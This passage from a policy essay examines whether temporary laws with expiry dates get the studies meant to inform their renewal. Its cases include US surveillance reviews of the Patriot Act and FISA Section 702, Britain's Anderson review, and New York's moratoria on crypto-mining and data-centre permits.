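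Assembly Bill 1215 did not require a study of what police forces would have done with the software, or of how accurately it could identify people in shaky, badly lit body-camera footage. Useful research appeared anyway. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests showing that many face recognition programs produced more false matches for some racial groups than for others. But it had tested them on mugshots and on visa, immigration and border photographs, which are usually much clearer than body-camera footage.

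In 2022 a bill to make the ban permanent failed, and the state-wide ban lapsed on 1 January 2023. A later bill to bring it back for a few more years also failed. There is no sign that legislators had learned that the software was safe. Supporters of the ban had to win a new vote to keep it, and they had no commissioned study to bring to that vote. The toy ban will also lapse unless legislators vote to extend it, and no study has been commissioned to inform that vote so far.

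In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. It ordered no study of AI's harms or of the state laws it would have suspended. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on enforcement from the bill.

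Exformation had called for a five-year freeze so that Congress could study the technology. The bill would have set a ten-year freeze without ordering a study. It would also have prevented states from producing evidence by testing their own rules. Ranchordás recalls that Justice Louis Brandeis suggested in 1932 that a state could act as a laboratory, trying out a policy "without risk to the rest of the country". AI companies would have kept operating during the freeze, so researchers could have observed any harms, but not whether a state's rules reduced them, because no state could have enforced its rules.

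Later, in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that were onerous or conflicted with federal policy, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. This was literally a mandated study, but a list of laws that conflict with the administration's policy would not show which of them protect people, so it would be of little help to Congress in deciding whether a freeze was wise.

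### What else an expiry date is for

Legislators can have reasons to want an expiry date that have nothing to do with evidence. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) argue that a date gives opponents of a law a second chance to fight it, when its supporters will carry the burden of persuasion. Supporters can accept this because people who benefit from the law, or come to rely on it, are likely to join the campaign to renew it. Both sides can agree to a date while expecting to win later, and neither needs a study to do so. It is plausible but not settled that expiry dates win votes, since Underhill and Ayres found no overall rise in support when they tested this in a survey experiment.

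Expiry dates can also make a law look cheaper. When Congress cut taxes in 2017, it set many of the cuts to expire, including 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes until the end of 2025. Underhill and Ayres report a projected cost of $1.5 trillion over ten years, compared with $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates. Watchdogs accused Congress of hiding the true cost, because later lawmakers would probably renew the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of the individual cuts permanent, in the same bill from which the Senate had just removed the AI freeze. The expiry dates were useful in 2017 because they lowered the cost estimate, which they would have done even if nobody ever studied the cuts.

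Something similar happens in Israel. Mickey Rosenthal, a former member of the Knesset, told Shomrim that temporary provisions are easier to enact because they don't require extra staff and the Finance Ministry dislikes long-term commitments. If that is right, temporary provisions appeal partly because they commit the government to so little, and a proper evaluation, which takes money and people, would reduce that appeal.

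Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, who documented such political uses in Israel, consider it illegitimate to make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition. This seems right when legislators use the expiry date to avoid questions. It is too strict as a general rule, because legislators who disagree sometimes have to choose between a temporary law and no law, and both sides can compromise honestly. Such a compromise is suspect when legislators promise to review the law later but don't arrange for any new evidence to review.

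It is hard to say whether SB 867's expiry date was a concession of this sort. It was in the first draft, before any recorded vote, and the final margins suggest that a permanent ban might have passed too. Children Now still used the date to argue for the bill, telling the committee that the bill "does not chill innovation" and stressing that the moratorium was temporary.

Opponents of a temporary ban have a reason to want a study, since favourable findings would help them end the ban. They could ask for one in return for dropping their opposition. The two groups registered against SB 867 in June 2026 asked for other things. The Civil Justice Association of California wanted a clearer definition of a toy, and the California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law.

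## Who produces the evidence: lessons from surveillance law

A legislature that orders a study has to choose who will carry it out. US surveillance law has the longest record of such choices. Since 2001 Congress has repeatedly given intelligence agencies new powers with an expiry date, and several kinds of reviewer have reported on how the agencies used them. The choice of reviewer matters more here than in most fields because nearly all the data is secret, so everyone else has to rely on what the reviewer could see and publish.

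### Four possible reviewers

The agency that uses the power can report on itself, or an inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own staff, can audit it. Congress has also created an independent body for this purpose, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Britain has used a single appointed reviewer, an outside lawyer with a security clearance.

| Reviewer | Access to secret data | Independence | Staff | Power to publish |
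|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Complete | None | Large, but with other work to do | Chooses what to release beyond what the law requires |
| Inspector general | Wide, within its own department | Reaches its own findings, but the president can dismiss it | Hundreds at the Justice Department | Publishes after agencies remove classified passages |
| US privacy board | Wide, across federal agencies | Five members with fixed terms, no more than three from one party | A few dozen at most | Must publish as much as secrecy allows |
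| Appointed reviewer (UK) | Wide, with agencies' cooperation | An outsider, but a minister makes the appointment | A handful | The prime minister may remove secret material but must tell Parliament |

Practice has often fallen short of this. The FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general for years, until Congress strengthened the right of access in 2016. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, though not the one at the Justice Department. Everyone in the table except the agency also starts with records the agency made.

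### What auditors found in the FBI's files

When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of two powers. One was the national security letter, a demand for phone, bank or internet records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act had made these letters much easier to use. The number of requests the FBI made with them rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 39,000 in 2003.

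The inspector general's report came out in March 2007, a year after Congress ordered it. It is a good test of self-reporting because the auditors compared the FBI's figures with its case files. In 77 files from four field offices, they found 17% more letters than the FBI's database recorded, so the figures Congress had been receiving were too low.

The gap in reported violations was much larger. The FBI had identified 26 possible violations nationwide, over three years and some 143,000 requests. In just those 77 files, the auditors found 22 more that the FBI had not reported. They had no reason to think the four offices were unusual. They also found that a headquarters unit had sent phone companies at least 739 letters that demanded records urgently, sometimes when there was no emergency, and promised legal papers that often did not exist.

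The auditors found no criminal misconduct. Much of the trouble was carelessness and confusion about the rules, which an agency has difficulty noticing in itself. The FBI stopped sending the urgent letters and set up a new compliance office.

But the most revealing audit in this record examined national security letters, and the power to issue them had no expiry date. Congress did not tighten the rules for the letters until 2015.

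### Section 215 and the phone records

The other power was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for an order to hand over business records and other "tangible things". This one did expire, so its audits could in principle inform a renewal:

| Inspector general's report | Years it covered | Next expiry date |
|---|---|---|
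| March 2007 | 2002–2005 | 31 December 2009 |
| March 2008 | 2006 | 31 December 2009 |
| May 2015 | 2007–2009 | 1 June 2015 |
| September 2016 | 2012–2014 | 15 December 2019 |

Congress had ordered the first two reports, and they arrived in plenty of time. They described a power that the FBI used sparingly. The public versions left out that, since May 2006, the court had also been using Section 215 to let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Some members of Congress could read about the programme in classified documents but could not discuss it in open debate. Congress extended Section 215 once in 2010 and twice in 2011, the last time for four years.

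The third report came out on 21 May 2015, eleven days before the next expiry. The agents interviewed for it could not name a major case development that had come from Section 215 records, though they said the records helped them develop leads. This would have been useful to know in 2011, but by 2015 the information was at least six years old and the debate had shifted to other questions.

It had moved on because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the existence of the phone records programme in June 2013. The privacy board investigated and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. By three votes to two, the members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters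 published their reasons, which showed that the members disagreed mainly about the law and about how much weight to give possible future benefits.

In June 2015, a day after Section 215 expired, Congress restored it and banned bulk collection. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to get those linked to a specific search term. This is roughly what one would expect if Congress had followed the board, but a presidential review group had also criticised the programme, and a federal appeals court had ruled it unlawful in May 2015. The board's report probably helped, since it answered the question of whether the programme worked. It seems very unlikely that the report would have had the same effect without Snowden's leaks.

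The replacement did not do much better. In February 2020 the board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years, and that only two of the resulting intelligence reports contained information the FBI did not already have. The NSA had already shut the program down. Section 215 expired in March, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

### Section 702 and the two-year renewal

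Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Americans' communications with these targets end up in the same databases, where the FBI can search for them without a warrant. The main dispute at recent renewals has been whether the FBI should need one.

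*Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) recounts that in 2022 the surveillance court found the FBI had run about 278,000 improper searches for Americans. Congress responded in April 2024 by renewing the law with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)*. The renewal required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one afterwards. The House very narrowly rejected a warrant requirement.

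Earlier renewals had run for about five years. Marquis explains that House Speaker Mike Johnson cut this one to two years to win more votes. The new expiry date, 20 April 2026, left little time to find out whether the changes worked. The same law gave the inspector general about eighteen months to report on the FBI's searches, so the report was due only six months before Congress had to decide again.

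The inspector general delivered the report in October 2025 and concluded that the FBI was "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying of U.S. persons". Most remaining errors were administrative. The number of searches had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. Staff gave the auditors reasons for the drop other than better discipline: paperwork, fatigue from constant audits, and fear of being punished for a mistake.

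These findings look solid, but they have a weakness that the 2007 audit did not. Marquis notes that the inspector general relied on statistics from the Justice Department's National Security Division, the same figures the surveillance court had used to reach a similar conclusion in March 2025. The division is at least separate from the FBI, and a fall this large is unlikely to be a counting error.

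The figures also had a known gap. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice who testified to Congress in January, said the FBI had not followed the required procedures, such as getting a lawyer's approval, for one of its search methods. The method appears to be a "filter function" in an FBI database. If the FBI did not count filtering as searching, both the totals and the compliance rates omit those searches. Goitein added that the inspector general had cautioned that it was much too soon to call the problem solved.

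### A watchdog with one member

The privacy board was supposed to supply a second opinion. It had five seats and needed three members for a quorum. In December 2024, while it still had a quorum, it approved a new study of Section 702. In 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one member, the Republican Beth Williams (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). A federal court ruled the firings unlawful, and the government appealed. As of April 2026, the case was on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar one (Cato Institute, 2026).

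The board's staff finished the study anyway. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out on 2 April, eighteen days before the law was due to expire. According to a footnote on the first page of the summary, no quorum of the board voted on the report.

The staff concluded that Section 702 was one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 changes seemed to be working. They put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.5%, a figure from a Justice Department report covering April to November 2024. They acknowledged that it was "not possible to assess fully" what the changes had achieved. They judged that the filter function had probably posed minimal risk to privacy, because its results would mostly have overlapped with those of the original search.

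The staff also warned of the opposite danger, that agents who avoided proper searches could miss threats. The FBI ran 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025, still 87% fewer than in 2023. The concern is reasonable, but no figure in the report could settle it, because nobody can count the threats an agent would have found with a search that never took place.

Critics attacked the author more than the content. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that the report came from a single member hostile to civil liberties and "should not be taken seriously". A spokesperson replied that the board had adopted rules for such reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. Supporters welcomed the report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) said the report made a strong case for renewal and "could hardly be more timely".

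Hamadanchy's dismissal goes too far. The report is detailed and includes figures that don't help the government. For example, searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The report also records a 93% fall in searches for Americans within 2021, after the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default. A footnote explains that one employee, looking for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat, had run nearly all the searches in the first half of that year. The percentage is therefore poor evidence that the new default worked, and only somebody with access to the records could have discovered the reason.

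Losing the other members meant that in 2026 nobody on the board was in a position to write the opposing case. In September 2023, a full board split three to two over Section 702, and the majority recommended that a court approve searches for information about Americans. Congress did not follow that advice, but it had both sides' arguments in one document.

The report also shows how much outsiders depend on the agency. When the staff asked why sensitive searches had nearly quadrupled, the FBI replied that it had not formally surveyed the reasons. It had no comparable figures for earlier years. It also could not reconstruct some of its older search data because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff.

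### The opinion nobody can read

The surveillance court may have produced the most important evidence. It must approve the programme's rules every year, and did so on 17 March 2026. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the judge found serious issues with the filtering tools agencies use on the collected data.

That seems hard to reconcile with the staff's view that the risk was probably minimal, though the two may not have covered exactly the same tools. The staff analyzed the agencies' procedures only up to the versions the court approved in 2025. Readers outside the government can't compare the two documents because the opinion is still secret. In April, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days. The government didn't do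 so, and it also missed the legal deadline of 180 days, which fell on 13 September.

*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that withholding the rebuke is illegal. EPIC, a privacy group, sued on 24 November to obtain it. The court scores higher on access and independence than any reviewer in the table, because agencies must disclose their procedures to get its approval and its judges have lifetime tenure. But the Director of National Intelligence controls when the public sees the court's findings.

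### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress missed the April date, extending the law first to 30 April and then to 12 June. By early June, a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement seemed possible, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. A temporary extension failed in the House on 11 June (AP, 2026), and the law expired at the end of the next day.

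So an appointment influenced the outcome more than any of the studies did. The inspector general and the board's staff had described how the FBI behaved under certain rules and certain officials. A legislator who expected new officials to behave differently could reasonably trust those findings less without ignoring them.

The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders, and the instructions to companies that depend on them, in force until the orders expire. The surveillance court read a similar clause in an earlier law the same way in 2008. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, agrees that the March approval remains valid for its full year, to March 2027. After that,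 without a new law, the government would generally have to get a separate court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

If the law expires, then, almost nothing changes for about nine months. This removes much of the pressure on both sides. It also gives Congress more time to consider evidence, and that time would be more useful if the government released the court's opinion.

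Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January 2027. They included Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, who predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waited (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). One Republican senator described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November that this would avoid a proper debate. Senator Ron Wyden, the law's best-known critic, said that real reform had never felt so close (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

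The law was still expired in early December 2026, but collection continued. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include a renewal, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the question as open on 4 December.

### Britain's appointed reviewer

Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 had a less promising start than any of these laws. The European Union's highest court had struck down the rules that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, and the British government rushed a replacement through Parliament in four days that July. The act was set to expire on 31 December 2016 and required a review of the country's surveillance powers, provisions meant to make the rushed law acceptable.

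The act gave the job to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, then David Anderson, a barrister. It listed the subjects to cover, including the threats, the safeguards and the case for new legislation, and asked for the report by 1 May 2015 if practicable. Anderson's *A Question of Trust*, with 124 recommendations, came out on 11 June 2015, which left Parliament more than eighteen months before the act expired.

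The Investigatory Powers Act, which replaced it in November 2016, took up a good deal of the report:

| Anderson's proposal | What the 2016 act did |
|---|---|
| Replace a tangle of surveillance laws with one clear law | Mostly adopted |
| Have judges, instead of ministers, authorise interception warrants | Partly adopted: a minister issues the warrant and a judge must approve it |
| Merge three oversight commissioners' offices into one new commission | Partly adopted: one commissioner replaced the three, without a separate commission |
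| Allow appeals from the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints | Adopted |
| Don't make companies keep records of the websites people visit without a detailed case for it | The government published its case, and the act allows retention for up to a year |
| Keep bulk collection, with stricter safeguards | Adopted |

The opposition was not satisfied on bulk collection, so the government asked Anderson for a second review while the bill was before Parliament. He had a small team with access to secret case studies. In August 2016, he found that the agencies had proved their need for three of the four bulk powers and had a plausible but unproven case for the fourth, bulk hacking. Parliament approved all four and created a panel of technical advisers, as Anderson had recommended.

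Anderson shares the credit with two other groups. A parliamentary committee had already called for a single law in March 2015, and a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, reported that July. The committee wanted ministers to keep authorising warrants, while Anderson mostly wanted judges to do it. The final compromise looks more like the panel's plan than either of theirs. Anderson's review did not settle whether it was lawful to make companies keep everyone's records. The EU's court ruled against the 2014 act in December 2016, ten days before the act expired, and the government had to amend the new act in 2018.

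Even so, legislators used this study. Anderson had weaker formal protection than the American board, as one person appointed by a minister. But the government needed a new law by a fixed date, Anderson's instructions covered what that law should contain, and the report came early enough for ministers to draft a bill around it. Politicians on different sides also accepted Anderson's reputation for independence. A statute can't guarantee such a reputation, and a government that wanted a more favorable report could have picked somebody else.

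### When companies hold the data

In all these cases the government held the records, so a law could order one part of the government to open its files to another. With AI, companies hold most of the data, including conversations with users, safety test results, and logs of what their systems did. Inspectors general usually have no authority over these companies. A state agency required to study chatbots could start with less access to records than the privacy board had when it had only one member.

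Letting companies report on themselves is easy, but the figures can mislead. In California's planned annual reports on companion chatbots, each company must state how many times it referred a user to a crisis service. A chatbot that fails to recognise a suicidal user makes no referral, so the least careful company could report the lowest number. The FBI's count of 26 violations was similarly misleading because it included only those the FBI had noticed.

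A reviewer could correct for this by reading a sample of conversations directly, just as the auditors in 2007 needed to read only 77 of the FBI's files. A few thousand conversations, drawn at random by somebody outside the company, would give a reasonable estimate of how often a chatbot misses a user in crisis. The reviewer would need a legal right to draw the sample, because the company could otherwise pick conversations that made it look good.

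The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to a model, including its source code. These powers are stronger than those in most AI study clauses, but they mainly cover testing the model and do not clearly extend to records of how people use it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits every year. The auditors get good access, but the companies they audit hire and pay them.

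Outsiders can test AI products that are on sale, which they could not do with the NSA's phone records programme. The consumer group that tested the Kumma teddy bear, for example, only had to buy one. If a renewal depends on whether a product will give a child dangerous instructions, universities and consumer groups can probably find out without the manufacturer's help. To learn how often this happens in ordinary homes, or what happens to the children afterwards, they need the company's records or a long study of families.

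Those records also have to exist. The FBI's missing search data shows the risk of ordering a study near the end of a law's life. AI companies delete conversations and retire models, so a duty to keep a sample would have to begin on the day the law takes effect. Definitions matter from that day too, because if "incident" excludes something that later proves important, as "search" may have excluded the FBI's filtering, nobody will have counted it.

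Privacy is a serious objection to letting government reviewers read chatbot conversations. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and reading those conversations is a kind of surveillance. Removing names helps less than it seems to, because people often identify themselves in what they write. Reviewers could work on the company's computers and take away only totals, which lowers the risk but makes it harder for others to check the work.

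Companies will also want to keep parts of a report confidential as trade secrets, much as intelligence agencies do with classified material. The British approach seems better than the American one here, because legislators should at least know before they vote that a passage has been removed. A publication deadline alone may not be enough, since the US government missed one in September 2026 and the opinion was still secret more than two months later.

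## Whether the study arrives before the law expires

Anderson's review of British surveillance powers was six weeks late but still influenced the new law. The third audit of Section 215 reached Congress too close to the expiry date to help much. A study's usefulness can depend more on how much time the law leaves after it than on whether it meets its deadline.

### The steps of a study

A new council needs nominations and can't meet until enough members have taken their seats, while an existing agency can start at once. If the law provides no money for the study, though, the agency has to take staff off other work or wait for the next budget.

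The researchers then decide which questions to answer and how, a step called scoping, and often consult the public about it. They collect data, which is slow if companies hold it and have no duty to hand it over. They write a draft, publish it for comment, and respond to the comments in a final version. Legislators can start their part only after that. It usually involves hearings, a bill, votes in two chambers and a governor's signature.

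Legislative sessions often end before a law expires, which leaves legislators less time to renew it. New York's legislature usually ends its session in early June, so members who want to renew a law that expires in November have to do so by then, unless someone calls them back into session. A report published in July would miss that deadline by a month, even though the law would still have four months left.

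### New York's ban on mining permits

New York had almost exactly this arrangement from 2022 to 2024. Some Bitcoin companies had taken over old gas-fired power plants upstate to power their computers. Bitcoin uses a great deal of electricity because its method, proof of work, has thousands of machines compete to solve puzzles that get harder as more machines join.

*An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (New York State Legislature, 2021), which the governor signed in November 2022, barred the state for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel plants that powered such mines. It also barred the state from renewing a permit if that would let the mine use more electricity. The law required the Department of Environmental Conservation to study the industry and publish a final report within a year.

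This left a second year to use the findings, including the whole 2024 legislative session. But the law also required 120 days of public comment on a draft and a hearing in each of eight regions, and it provided no money for any of this. To finish on time, the department had to publish its draft by 25 July 2023, eight months after the governor signed the law, and even then it would have had no time to respond to the comments.

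The department came nowhere near that timetable:

| Date | Event | Days since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2022 | Governor Hochul signs the law | 0 |
| 22 November 2023 | Final study due | 365 |
| 9 February 2024 | Comments close on the draft scope | 444 |
| 10 April 2024 | Department announces the final scope | 505 |
| 22 November 2024 | Ban ends | 731 |
| 21 May 2025 | Department publishes the draft study | 911 |
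| 25 September 2025 | Comments close on the draft study | 1,038 |

The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation was still taking comments on what to study eleven weeks after the study was due. When the department published its *Notice of Availability of Final Scope* (2024), the legislature had about two months left in its session, so the study could no longer realistically inform a renewal. The draft came out six months after the ban ended and eighteen months after the final version was due.

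The department took more than half of the 911 days before the draft to settle the study's scope. Collecting data and writing took another 406 days, and the comment period took 127. Even if scoping had taken no time, those two steps would have lasted until 8 May 2024, well past the one-year deadline and about a month before legislators adjourned. The deadline was unrealistic for this kind of study, and the two-year ban was barely long enough.

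It isn't clear why scoping took so long. In *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), a policy advocate at Earthjustice, an environmental law group, urged the governor to make sure the department had enough resources. That hints at a staffing problem but doesn't establish one. The department was also struggling with bigger tasks. According to Columbia Law School's *To Implement or Not to Implement* (2025), it had to issue rules for meeting the state's climate targets by 1 January 2024 and still hadn't proposed any in late 2025.

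Environmental groups sued over the climate rules in March 2025 and won in October, when a judge ordered the department to issue them by February 2026. The governor said the state would appeal. Seven months is fairly quick for a lawsuit, but a similar one over the mining study would have used up most of the year left before the ban ended. The court could then have ordered the department to finish the study, but the department would still have needed time to do so.

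### What the state got for the wait

The legislature had asked for a generic environmental impact statement. An environmental impact statement usually describes the likely effects of one project, the alternatives to it and ways to reduce the damage, but a generic one covers a class of projects or a policy. *Generic environmental impact statements*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, allows a generic statement to be "broader, and more general" than one about a single site, and in some cases to rest on conceptual information. Officials can draw on it when they later review a particular plant.

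That format is more useful to people who issue permits than to people who vote on bans, because it sets out effects and options but doesn't have to say whether a particular ban should continue. Even for permits, the department said that the study could inform reviews of individual mines but not replace them, according to *Cryptic No More* (2025), a summary of the draft by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

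The draft also had a serious gap in its data. The study was supposed to cover how much electricity each mine consumed, but the law didn't require the mines to report it. The department found public information on 11 operations and couldn't confirm that they all used proof of work. It assumed that they did and that they ran at full capacity, and estimated their emissions at about three million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. This probably overstates the emissions of those 11, and it omits any mine the department didn't find. The draft's policy options ranged from banning new mines to requiring disclosure of energy sources and emissions, which would have helped the department with its own study.

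Public comment turned up things the draft had missed. According to a summary by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany (2025), 28 environmental organisations said that miners sometimes paid a tenth of what households paid for electricity, and that the draft ignored how this raised everyone else's bills. Anna Kelles, the Assembly member who sponsored the ban, had wanted an agency study partly because the public would have a say in it. She thought the agency's process was far better than the task force of political appointees proposed in a different bill, which the governor had vetoed. She may well have been right, but comment periods and hearings in eight regions take months, and the law did not allow time for them.

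The same groups asked the department to finalise the study as soon as possible. There is no sign that it has done so, which makes the final version more than three years overdue.

Legislators have used the draft anyway. Kelles and a Senate colleague cited the draft's estimate that emissions from existing mines would cause about $10.6 billion in damage between 2024 and 2050, and proposed a tax of 2 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger mines use (New York State Assembly, *Krueger, Kelles Introduce Legislation to Establish Cryptocurrency Mining Excise Tax*). The Assembly put the tax in its budget proposal in March 2026, when neither the Senate nor the governor had endorsed it (Bloomberg Government, *New York Lawmakers Push Crypto Mining Tax to Lower Energy Costs*, 2026). Negotiators left it out of the budget bill in May, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

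The study therefore had some influence on a debate about taxes but none on whether to renew the ban, the decision the two-year limit was supposed to set up.

The lapse may have done little harm. When the law passed, Mantius (2022) pointed out in *New York’s cryptomining law spotlights industry’s massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* that it didn't affect the two plants already mining Bitcoin, and that poor market conditions made new ones unlikely even without a ban. The state could also refuse a permit under its climate law, as it had already done for one of the two plants, Greenidge Generation on Seneca Lake.

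The study requirement played a small part in that case. Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit* reports that a regional director of the department cited both the ban and the required study as reasons when upholding the refusal in 2024. In November 2025 the department changed course and settled with the company, letting it keep mining into 2030 in return for an immediate 25% cut in its permitted emissions and a 44% cut by the permit's fifth year. The comment period on the draft study had closed only weeks before. The department settled without a finished study, although this was the case where one was most likely to help it decide how to treat a Bitcoin plant.

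### How often agencies miss deadlines

Agencies often miss deadlines like this. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a research group in Washington, found that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines in environmental laws. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found that deadlines in federal rulemaking make agencies act sooner, but only modestly, and warned that a tight deadline can push an agency to cut back on public consultation.

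The best-known figures on AI come from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), in which Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked whether US agencies had carried out two executive orders and a 2020 law on AI. By late 2022, they could find public evidence of compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, and 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a required plan for regulating AI. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true compliance rate was probably somewhat higher.

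Those figures are now old, and a later audit was much more favourable. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 requirements of President Biden's 2023 order on AI that had come due by that March, and found that agencies had met them all. These were mostly management tasks, such as issuing guidance and setting up groups to hire AI specialists, and the White House was watching closely. Such tasks are easier than measuring the effects of an industry that doesn't have to report its electricity use.

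None of these counts covers studies under temporary laws, so they are only a rough guide. But the two-year moratorium in the worked example needed a 62.5% chance that its study would arrive on time and be followed. An agency that meets 40% of its deadlines would fall short of that even if every on-time study were followed.

### Two pauses on data centres

In 2026 New York's governor and legislature each produced a pause on large data centres but handled the timing in opposite ways.

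Governor Hochul's executive order of 14 July covers data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. It directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside their permit applications, except those already complete, while another agency, the Department of Public Service, prepares a generic environmental impact statement. Local permits can go ahead. Much more power is at stake than there was with Bitcoin. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), data centres' requests to connect to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026. The Greenidge plant produces about a tenth of a gigawatt.

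Accounts differ on when the pause ends. The Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) and Axios both described it as lasting up to a year. But in *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the order as pausing permitting until the agency submits its final statement and findings, with no "hard deadline" for either. DLA Piper, another law firm, reads it the same way, which would make one year a target rather than a limit.

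The target is ambitious, since the mining study took more than a year just to settle its scope. The Department of Public Service has a head start because it was already examining how data centres affect the grid and who should pay, and its staff must publish proposals on that by 12 February 2027. But the new statement must also cover water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and it requires a public hearing and a comment period.

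New York has run an open-ended pause like this before. In 2008 it stopped issuing permits for high-volume fracking, a way of extracting gas from shale, until the Department of Environmental Conservation had finished a generic statement on it, which took until 2015. Mantius notes that the department's findings became the basis for the state's ban on fracking, which Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced in December 2014. The study succeeded as evidence for policy, because it answered the question and the state based its decision on the findings. The wait of nearly seven years suited people who opposed fracking but hurt landowners who had hoped to lease their land.

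Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the legislature passed its bill on 4 June, before the governor's order, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The bill covers more data centres than the order because its threshold is 20 megawatts. It bans new state environmental permits for one year, but gives the environment department eighteen months to publish a final report on data centres.

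Unless the ban starts later than the rest of the law, the report is due six months after the ban ends. The New York State Legislature's bill again requires 120 days of comment on a draft. The department could publish that draft fourteen months in and still finish on time, so it could meet every deadline without publishing anything before permits resume. If the governor signed the bill in December 2026, the ban would end in December 2027 and the report would be due in June 2028, just as the legislative session ends. Legislators would probably take it up in January 2029.

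The bill doesn't depend on its ban as heavily as the mining law did, because it also contains permanent rules. For example, data centres would have to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and from 2030 the larger ones would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources. The report is also supposed to recommend further laws. This is a reasonable way to order a study, but it leaves the one-year ban with no obvious purpose other than delay.

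The bill had still not become law six months after it passed. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on 2 December that it was on its way to the governor and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted it signed. If the bill becomes law while the governor's order stands, permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more will stay frozen until the Department of Public Service finishes its statement, but data centres between 20 and 50 megawatts could get permits again after a year.

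Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, reported in July that Greenidge now calls itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, wants another 200 megawatts from the grid and intends to turn its Bitcoin mine into a data centre. The environment department would not say whether the pause applied, only that it had received no new application. Greenidge was mining Bitcoin in 2023, but if the study of Bitcoin mines comes out in 2027, it may describe an industry that has moved on to AI.

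### Maine's better timetable

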